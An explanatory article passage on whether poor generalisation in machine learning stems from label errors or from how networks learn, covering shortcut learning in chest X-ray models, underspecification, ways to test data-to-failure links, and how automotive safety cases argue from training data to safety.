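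Machine labels can occasionally be better than human ones. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information using Vision Language Models*, Chen, Khaitan and Djuric (2026), who work at the self-driving company Aurora, used a vision-language model to identify a car's make, model and generation from camera images and supply its factory dimensions. They compared the results with 3,821 of Aurora's own vehicle labels. The best model's lengths differed from the human labels by 26 centimetres on average. In a small number of the worst disagreements, the human label was wrong. Only the rear half of one Volvo had reflected the lidar, and the annotators' box was 62 centimetres too short. Their box for a partly hidden Cadillac was 35 centimetres too short.

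The team repeated the comparison on the public Waymo Open Dataset and found that the model's dimensions often fitted the images better than the labels did. The model's advantage is less clear than this suggests, because Aurora's boxes leave out small protrusions, while Waymo's seem to include mirrors and antennas. One Prius was 40 centimetres wider in the Waymo label than in the factory specification, and one pickup was 92 centimetres taller. Neither set of dimensions is wrong, since a car squeezing through a narrow gap may well need the width with the mirrors.

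### When errors depend on the image

The averaging argument assumes that every image within a class is equally likely to get a wrong label. Errors may still depend on the true class, so annotators can confuse trucks with cars more often than with frogs. Rolnick and colleagues state that their noise could depend on the correct class "but not on the image itself".

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the limit drops to s/(s + 1) when the errors fall on only s of the wrong classes. For a single wrong class it is 50%, however many classes there are. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was 78% with 40% of the labels wrong in this way and 12% with 60% wrong. A missing label in a detection dataset always turns an object into background, a single wrong class, so the limit of 90% or 99.9% does not apply.

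If the errors also depend on the image, the overall error rate is not very informative. For example, annotators might miss five of 900 nearby pedestrians and 60 of 100 distant ones. Only 6.5% of all the labels would be missing, but 60% of those for distant pedestrians would be, so the most frequent label for a distant pedestrian would be "background". Ten times as much data from the same annotators would contain 1,000 distant pedestrians with about 600 missing labels, which would make the wrong answer more certain.

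Oyen and colleagues tested this kind of error on artificial data consisting of points on a plane in ten classes. In their intended worst case, which mislabelled the clearest examples as the next most likely class, accuracy fell markedly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Errors on borderline examples did less harm. On CIFAR-10, a milder version made almost no difference at 20%, but at 40% it lowered accuracy from 86% to 78% for one training method. Misjudging a blurred smudge therefore probably does less damage than following an instruction to skip every pedestrian below a certain size, including those who are plainly visible.

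Human labelling errors do depend on the image. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. In one set, which used one worker's label per image, 17% of the labels were wrong. The team then made an artificial copy with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but placed the errors at random within each class. An ordinary network lost about two percentage points of accuracy when trained with the random errors and about eight when trained with the human ones.

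People tend to mislabel images that look alike, so their errors form patterns. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found clusters of such errors in the same data, especially among deer and cats. These patterns weaken the case for early stopping, which relies on wrong labels having nothing in common. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more easily than random ones.

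Training methods built for noisy labels recover much of the lost accuracy. DivideMix, for example, picks out the labels that are probably correct, treats the remaining images as unlabelled, and trains two networks together. It reached 95% accuracy with the human labels, better than the ordinary network with clean ones. On a harder version with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels, it reached 71%, while the ordinary network reached 77% with clean labels. However, these are all classification results, for images that have a label even if it is wrong. When a pedestrian has no box, such a method has much less information to use.

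In driving data, labelling errors are concentrated on difficult objects, which are typically small, distant or partly hidden. For example, the two short boxes in Aurora's data were both drawn around partly hidden cars. Both erred in the same direction because annotators who fit a box to the visible lidar points tend to make it too short. A detector trained on many such boxes would learn to underestimate the length of partly hidden cars, and averaging over the labels would not remove the error.

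Replacing the annotators with a program does not remove this dependence. The vision-language models that Chen and colleagues tested all misidentified a Hyundai 90 metres away and mistook a partly hidden minivan for an SUV. Human annotators and labelling programs have trouble with many of the same objects, though they may make different mistakes, so pooling their labels will help least with the objects that have the most labelling errors.

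## The case that models fail even when the labels are correct

A detector could still fail even if annotators corrected every short box and added every missing pedestrian in its training labels. Some researchers think models fail in new places mainly because of how networks learn, rather than because of label errors. A network can learn any rule that reproduces the labels, and there is often an easier rule than the one the developers intended.

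### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team put the shapes in other positions. Although every label was correct, the network had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes rather than their appearance.

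The team calls a rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails under other conditions. At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also give the right answers on an ordinary test set, so it can't distinguish them. Photographs have the same problem. Most cows stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cows correctly but miss a cow on a beach. A car's pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on zebra crossings, because many of the pedestrians in its training images are on one.

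The network learns the easier rule partly because of the loss. Under cross-entropy, if the network gives the correct class a score of *p*, the correction to its output is proportional to 1 − *p*. Once position alone has brought the score to 0.99, that factor is only 0.01, which leaves little to make the network learn shapes. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. The architecture matters too, because their network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

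### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. Studies of these cases mostly report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

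In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on images from the first two sources. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

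Even the combined AUC of 0.931 was misleading, because the AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. If you pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first will usually come from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

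Another network identified the source hospital of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but removing the token would not have solved the problem. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* that networks can score well even on X-rays with the lungs masked out. *Mask of Truth* reports that such networks fall almost to chance on images from elsewhere.

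Using data from a single hospital does not necessarily prevent confounding. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished emergency-department images from ward images in all 6,254 cases. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Some of the labels in this study were wrong. Software had extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from written reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia that the radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Labelling therefore probably explains part of the difference between the hospitals. But most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a large difference would probably have remained even with better labels.

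A more extreme case arose in 2020, when many developers of COVID-19 detection models took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

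To find out what the networks relied on, the team edited the images. In one experiment, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and the positive patient's fell by a factor of nearly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. The lungs stayed the same, so the marker itself changed the prediction, at least for this pair of images.

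Simpler networks showed the same loss of performance, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The loss also remained when the team counted an external X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differing definitions of "positive" could not explain it either. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave considered clinical use of such models "rare or nonexistent", so these failures probably harmed few patients.

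### Hidden subgroups

Some shortcuts work in every hospital, so a test at a new hospital will not reveal them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined the errors of an existing network and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. A radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

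About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The researchers call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains subgroups the labels do not distinguish, and a good average score hides poor performance on one of them.

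The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on the drain, because patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. A network can also do worse on a hidden subgroup without using a shortcut. A network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are rare and hard to see. Faulty labels can also contribute. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, a network did worst on degenerative disease, and the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

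### Equal test scores, different models

A network that recognises the hospital scores better on the usual test than one that does not, so training tends to produce it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different kind of failure, called underspecification, in which several rules score equally well and chance determines which one the network learns.

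A very small model shows how it can happen. Suppose the model's score for pneumonia is

score = *a* × shadow + *b* × marker,

where "shadow" is 1 if the lungs show a shadow and "marker" is 1 if the X-ray carries a certain marker. In the training images, patients with pneumonia have both and everyone else has neither. Any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 then fit the data perfectly. Since the two inputs are always equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference *d* = *a* − *b* keeps its random starting value. Training therefore ends at *a* = (1 + *d*)/2.

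If *d* starts at 0.4, the model ends with *a* = 0.7, and if it starts at −0.6, with *a* = 0.2. Both models classify new images from the same hospital perfectly. At a hospital without markers, the first gives pneumonia patients a score of 0.7 and the second a score of 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.5 the second misses all of them. The two models differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights.

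To look for this effect in real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with different random seeds. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

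They found a similar pattern in ten networks for diabetic eye disease, which differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

Since the training data were identical, faulty data cannot explain the differences between the copies. But these differences are small compared with the loss all the copies shared. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, while changing the seed typically shifted it by two or three. The shared loss must come from something the copies had in common, which could be the photographs, the architecture or the training method. The evidence from medical images is also more limited, with only 287 test images from the unfamiliar camera. So developers have good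 reason not to treat models with equal test scores as interchangeable, but these experiments do not show that underspecification is the main cause of failure.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models lose less performance under changed conditions, but they do not avoid the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger classifier pretrained on a separate collection of 300 million images. It got 55.5% of the pixelated images right, almost three times as many as ResNet-50, but the accuracy of its copies still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

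Sourget and colleagues repeated the chest-drain test on six newer models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Five detected collapsed lungs better in images with drains. The sixth did little better than guessing on most diseases, so it is hardly an example of a model that avoids the shortcut.

A later test of one of the six, MedCLIP, found a much smaller gap, but the way the test grouped patients may explain this. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the model's internal features and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, compared with the 0.94 and 0.77 reported above. However, they also sorted the patients without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. If each AUC compares only patients within the same group, the drain no longer helps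 to separate the sick from the healthy, and the gap would shrink even for a model that relies on drains. A program had also supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. When the researchers looked at five of these images, three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none, and such errors can make it hard to measure a shortcut.

General-purpose models that answer questions about images also use shortcuts. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) added such marks to generated pictures of skin, and the open model OpenFlamingo gave a higher probability of cancer. When the prompt included example cases, the effect disappeared for lighter skin but remained for darker skin. The model had not been retrained,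 so its use of the shortcut depended on the prompt as well as on the training. The method needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to the leading commercial models, and the OpenFlamingo versions they tested have only three or four billion parameters.

Most models for microscope images of tissue are trained without labels, so label errors can't explain what those models learn. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined whether the images that a model represents as similar share a type of cancer or a hospital. The type of cancer mattered more in only one model, Virchow2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models. None was fully robust, but models trained on more data tended to do better. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even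 the better models represent some images mainly by non-biological features, such as those left by staining or scanning.

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. In the 2025 comparison, though, classification errors were biased towards images of the wrong class from the same hospital.

### Is a dataset with a shortcut defective?

People who see data as the root cause reply that a dataset in which the hospital predicts the disease is defective, even if all its labels are correct. The COVID-19 dataset had no positive images from NIH and no negative images from the other collection, which is a coverage gap. More careful collection can avoid at least some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast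 helped predict who had COVID-19. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts.

Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures had a limited impact on the COVID-19 models, whereas better data had "a very sizable impact". Rafferty and Rajan (2025) provide broader support in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven network architectures on each of four public X-ray datasets, and performance fell substantially when they tested the networks on the other datasets. Pedersen and colleagues conclude from this that the datasets, not the network designs, are the main cause of the drop. But all seven architectures learn by the same basic method, so the result does not rule out the training method as a cause.

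Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a data defect. If only wrong labels count, the network trained on the star-and-moon pictures failed without any defect in its data. If the term covers any fault relative to the intended use, those pictures were defective because none of them showed a star at the top left. But this broader definition fits almost any failure in new conditions, since one can nearly always name images that would have prevented it. The claim that data defects cause poor generalisation then becomes true almost by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

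Both sides can agree that either varying the positions in the training pictures or using a convolutional network would have prevented the failure in that experiment. They can usefully investigate which kind of change works for real models.

### Changing the data or changing the training

Zech and colleagues ran the clearest test of changing the data. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall, 5% of each group had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

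| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared. The architecture and training method were the same throughout, so the composition of the data caused the change. The gap closed mostly because the inflated score at the familiar hospitals fell. The improvement in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images, with their very unequal rates, did better in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.815, probably because it had several times as much data. Balancing a dataset by discarding images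 may therefore hurt performance more than it helps.

Other experiments support changing the data. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* trained three architectures to distinguish two types of lung cancer. When a hospital's training data included only one type, all three rarely misclassified that type at that hospital but misclassified the other type more often. *RoentMod* describes software that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. Existing models had used signs of one disease as a cue for another, and training with the edited images removed this shortcut.

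Data is harder to repair when nobody knows what the shortcut is. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset whose positive and negative images all came from one region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did much worse on images from elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* states that more data of the same kind may not help either, although it predicts that less biased and more accurately annotated data will reduce shortcut learning.

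The alternative is to change what training optimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which favours large subgroups. Suppose 80% of collapsed lungs have been treated with a drain, and one model has a loss of 0.1 on these and 0.9 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Another model has a loss of 0.3 on both groups, so its average is also 0.3. Ordinary training selects the first model, although it does badly on untreated patients. GroupDRO selects the second because it minimises the loss of the worst group.

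GroupDRO requires extra annotation before training because someone has to record which training images show a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that related methods need fewer of these labels but usually still assume that developers know the subgroups or can approximate them.

Changing the training can also fail completely if the shortcut and the disease always occur together. One common method minimises the information about an image's source in a network's internal features. In the COVID-19 dataset, the source matched the diagnosis exactly, so removing information about one would also remove information about the other. Reweighting the groups cannot help either, because the groups that would expose the shortcut, such as COVID-19 patients from NIH, are empty. Developers then need new images, or they need to know already which features are irrelevant so that they can remove the markers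 or design a network that cannot use them.

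## How a link from data to failure is tested

To test whether better data would have prevented a failure, researchers usually train two models that differ only in their data and compare the errors. Some tests need less compute because they avoid retraining, but they are less able to rule out other explanations.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Researchers can train one model on well-labelled data and a second on the same data with a known share of the labels made wrong, then score both on the same clean test set. They call the inserted errors synthetic noise. If they pick the labels at random, the altered examples have nothing else in common, so a drop in score larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the errors. Repeating the test at several error rates shows how quickly the harm grows.

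In mutation testing, software engineers put small faults into a working program to see whether its tests catch them. *Building Robust ML Systems against Training Data Faults*, a research group's page at the University of British Columbia, describes a tool called TF-DM that inserts faults into training data instead. In *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (2022), the group's Chan, Gujarati and colleagues mislabelled, duplicated or deleted training images. They called the model trained on the undamaged data the "golden model". Their main measure, the accuracy delta, is the share of the golden model's correct answers that the model trained on damaged data gets wrong.

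One of their datasets contained children's chest X-rays whose labels two doctors had checked. A standard network, ResNet-50, reached 90% accuracy with the original labels but only 55% after the team mislabelled 10% of the training images at random. The drop is much larger than the averaging argument predicts, since random errors between two classes should cancel until half the labels are wrong. The 5,239 training images may have been too few for the errors to cancel.

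The harm also depended on the training method. With the same 10% of wrong labels, the accuracy delta was 5% under label smoothing, which treats no label as certain, and 29% under label correction, which uses a second network to try to repair the labels. A result for one training method is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the same errors would do under another.

The accuracy delta needs a baseline because two networks trained on identical clean data can still make different errors. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the second will misclassify 10% of the images that the first gets right, giving an accuracy delta of 10% with no fault in the data. Real networks share many of their errors, so the true baseline is lower, but researchers have to train a second golden model to measure it.

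Chan and colleagues also assumed that their original datasets had no faults. If a dataset already contains errors, the test measures only the effect of adding more. The same group's follow-up, *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques* (2023), extends the method to object detection, where a label can give the wrong position as well as the wrong class.

The larger difficulty is that inserted errors may not resemble real ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wei and colleagues, human errors did about four times as much damage as random errors at the same rate. A more realistic test for driving would remove the labels of distant pedestrians more often than those of near ones. To do this properly, researchers first have to measure how often annotators miss pedestrians at each distance.

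Developers can also insert faults to check the test set, a use closer to mutation testing in software. For example, a developer could remove the labels of distant pedestrians from both the training and the test images. If the reported score hardly changes, it could not have revealed the same omission made accidentally by annotators.

### Correcting real errors and retraining

Re-annotation avoids the problem of artificial errors. Annotators relabel an existing dataset more carefully, and researchers train one model on the old labels and another on the new ones. They should score both models against corrected test labels. Cleanlab's *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits*, documentation from a company that makes software for finding label errors, warns that developers often make the mistake of correcting only their training labels. They then see no improvement,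 because the training and test sets no longer follow the same pattern.

Relabelling a dataset often changes the labelling rules as well as correcting errors. The new KITTI labels by Penquitt and colleagues, for example, include objects that the original rules excluded. A model trained on such labels may do better because errors were corrected or because the new rules match those used to label the test data. *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* describes careful annotation of parts of COCO and Open Images by professionals, but even they have to follow some rule about where a box ends, and it may differ from the original rule.

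*The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* (Chan, Li and Baris, 2024) used three sets of annotation criteria to produce three versions of the labels, then compared the versions on three detectors. If all three detectors perform best with the same version, the result is probably not specific to one architecture.

Researchers can test which kind of labelling error matters by correcting one kind at a time, adding the missing boxes in one version of the dataset and moving the misplaced ones in another. Adding boxes gives the model more labelled pedestrians to learn from and also stops training it to treat real people as background. To separate these two effects, researchers can remove whole images from the corrected dataset until it has as many labelled pedestrians as the original.

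### Changing what the dataset covers

Tests for coverage gaps remove or add a chosen kind of image. If a dataset has 9,000 daytime images and 1,000 night images, deleting the night images makes it both smaller and less varied, and either change could hurt the detector. Replacing the night images with 1,000 new daytime images keeps the size the same, so the original dataset should be compared with that version. Similarly, a test that adds 1,000 night images needs a second model trained with 1,000 extra daytime images instead.

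Even when the number of images is fixed, it is hard to change only one thing about a training set. If a team recorded all its night images in one city, removing them also removes that city's streets. Night images may also contain fewer pedestrians, so replacing them can increase the number of labelled people. Zech and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their X-ray experiment by fixing both the number of patients and the overall share with pneumonia.

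This kind of test can show that more night images would reduce misses at night, but not that a lack of them explains all the remaining misses. A pedestrian is harder to see in the dark however many night images the detector has trained on.

### Comparing slices

A slice comparison needs only a trained model and test data sorted by some property, with no retraining. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports one for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. Its detector found 97.9% of the pedestrians in the final test images, but only 84% of those cut off by the edge of the image.

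The low figure shows where the detector is weak but not why. People at the edge of the image are harder to recognise because they are partly out of view, and they are also rare, with only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images in this slice. More training examples might help a lot or hardly at all.

Of the detector's 4,255 misses in the final test, 4,126 were children. Borg and colleagues attribute this to distance, because nearly all the misses were more than 80 metres away, where a child covers few pixels. But the detector had also never trained on a child. Of the simulator's eight human figures, the team used three adults for training and kept the child for the final test. Adults walked the same routes and the detector missed only 128 of them, so distance alone does not explain the misses. The cause could be either the child's small size or the lack of children in the training data. Training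 another detector with the child in place of one of the adults would help to separate these two explanations.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Data attribution starts from a single prediction and gives every training example a score for how much it contributed. The classic method, the influence function, estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the formula, which with the sign written out is

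influence of example i = −∇f(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

Here f(z) is the output under investigation, such as the confidence score for a missed pedestrian, and L(zᵢ) is the loss on training example i. The gradient, ∇, is the rate at which a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training loss, and higher curvature limits how far one example can shift the weights. Read from right to left, the formula takes the gradient of one example's loss, adjusts it for the curvature to estimate the shift in the weights, and converts that shift into a change in the output. Park and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which only reverses the sign of every score.

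A model with a single parameter shows how the influence formula works. The model predicts the same box width, θ, for every pedestrian, and its loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)². It trains on 100 labels that average 40 pixels, so θ = 40. One of the labels is wrongly set to 90, and the gradient of its loss is 40 − 90 = −50. The curvature and the gradient of the output are both 1, so the influence is +50. Removing one label in 100 lowers its weight by 1/100, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.50 pixels. The actual average of the other 99 labels is 39.49, a fall of 0.51.

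The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl, which is often a poor description of a deep network. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights, so its Hessian would have some 56 trillion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. Most attribution methods also predict the effect of a group by adding up the scores of single examples, which can underestimate it. If a dataset contains 50 nearly identical images, removing all of them may change the model a lot even though removing any one changes little.

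Looking through the training images that an attribution method scores highest is not a reliable check of the method, because a training image can resemble the test image without having influenced the model's output. Park and colleagues instead judge a method by retraining. They train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in its subset, and check how closely the ranking of the predicted outputs matches that of the real ones. Influence functions did poorly on this test when applied to neural networks.

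The most accurate approach, datamodels, estimates the scores from retrained models, but this may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. TRAK needs only a few trained models. It replaces the network with a simpler approximation, for which there is already a good formula for estimating the effect of leaving out an example, and compresses the gradients by random projection. On CIFAR-10, it matched the accuracy of datamodels in between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time. The demonstrations covered image classifiers, image-text models and language models, so TRAK's accuracy on object detectors is less certain.

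Even a perfect attribution method can only score examples in the dataset. If a detector misses a person in a wheelchair because no training image shows one, the method will still return a ranked list of other images. A high score also doesn't mean a label is wrong, since a correctly labelled but unusual example can strongly influence a prediction. Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. A developer can correct the 100 most influential suspicious labels, retrain, and see whether the detector's confidence score for the missed pedestrian rises more than it does after correcting 100 other faulty labels.

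### From a perception error to a collision

These tests don't establish whether an error would do harm. To find out, researchers can run the planner, the software that decides how the car moves, in a simulator. They first measure, under different conditions, how often the detector misses objects and how far off its boxes are. They then add errors of the same kind to the simulator's list of true objects, give the planner the altered list, and compare its driving with a run on the true list. Because they control the errors, they can vary one property at a time, such as the distance at which a pedestrian disappears from the list.

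The result depends heavily on how the error model treats time. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in a video with 12 images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person in 12 consecutive images is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion. If the misses come in one-second blocks, the detector misses the person for a full second in every ten. Recall is 90% in both cases, but only the one-second misses are likely to cause a collision.

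The run with perfect perception is an important control because a car can hit a pedestrian even when detection works. In SMIRK's simulator tests, which used the real detector rather than modelled errors, the system braked without delay in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians but still hit two of the pedestrians. One was running towards a car that was only 20 metres away and moving at 58 km/h. Better training data could not have prevented that collision. Conversely, a counted detector error does not always lead to a wrong braking decision. Borg and colleagues show a detected pedestrian who counts as a false positive because the predicted box overlaps the labelled one too little, although braking for that person would have been correct.

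### Other reasons two models may differ

Two models trained on the same data differ if their random seeds differ. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across copies of the same network. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points, so a gain of three points after cleaning the labels could easily be due to chance. With ten runs on each version of the data, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.1 points.

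Tuning can favour one dataset as well. Developers choose the learning rate and the length of training by trial and error, usually on the original data. Keeping those settings for the corrected data gives the original data an unfair advantage, while tuning only the model trained on the corrected data favours the corrected data. Both models should get the same number of tuning trials. A larger dataset also gives the model more training steps if the number of passes stays the same, which is another reason to keep the size fixed.

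With a fixed confidence threshold, a small drop in scores can cause a complete loss of detections, as in the earlier calculation for missing labels. A fairer test sets each model's threshold so that both produce the same number of false positives per image, then compares how many objects each one misses.

If the test set has the same defects as the training set, the results are unreliable because the better model can score lower. Test sets are usually smaller than training sets, so it makes sense to correct the test labels first.

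### How many objects a comparison needs

Suppose one detector misses 5% of pedestrians and another misses 6%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. If each detector has its own independent test sample, the number of labelled pedestrians in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150.

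The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two miss rates vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference between them, so large differences are much easier to detect. Telling a miss rate of 5% from one of 10% takes only about 430 pedestrians in each sample.

Rare slices of a test set are usually too small to detect modest differences in miss rate. In nuScenes, 11.6% of the keyframes were taken at night. If pedestrians were spread evenly over the keyframes, a test set would need about 70,000 pedestrians to include 8,150 at night, and far more to study distant pedestrians at night. With SMIRK's 1,031 images of people at the edge of the view, a researcher could tell a miss rate of 16% from one of 21%, but not reliably from one of 20%.

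Even this estimate is too low when images are correlated, because the formula assumes independent observations. If each pedestrian appears in 20 consecutive images and the correlation between those images is 0.5, the required number of boxes rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, from 8,150 to about 85,600. SMIRK's final test has 202,712 images with a pedestrian, but they come from 1,848 simulated walks by three pedestrian figures.

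Running both detectors on the same images reduces the number of pedestrians needed, because only those that one detector finds and the other misses provide information about the difference in miss rates. If the detectors disagree on 2% of pedestrians and their miss rates still differ by one percentage point, about 1,570 pedestrians are enough. Comparing many slices increases the number needed, because it raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent slices and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 34%.

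### How a safety case argues from data to safety

Carmakers cannot run all these tests for every possible defect. They have to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, change the system where the risk is too high, and test it in the known hazardous scenarios. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk. Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, note that such standards leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

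ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies more directly to training data. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers derive requirements for a dataset from the AI system's safety requirements and the operational design domain. They then design and build the dataset, check that it meets those requirements and suits its intended use, and maintain it after the system goes on sale. The specification names properties such as completeness, independence and traceability. Traceability also matters for causal tests, because developers can retrain on an old version of the labels only if they can reconstruct it.

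The University of York's AMLAS method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), spells out the argument itself. Data must have four properties, and SMIRK's developers turned each into concrete requirements:

| Property | What AMLAS requires of the data | Examples from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A match with the intended conditions and sensors | Images show a road from the viewpoint of the car's own camera |
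| Completeness | Coverage of the ways those conditions vary | Pedestrians of every expected type, from 10 to 100 metres away |
| Balance | A suitable distribution of classes and features | Representation of both sexes and different ages |
| Accuracy | Labels that record what is really there | Every pedestrian correctly labelled, in a box that encloses the whole person |

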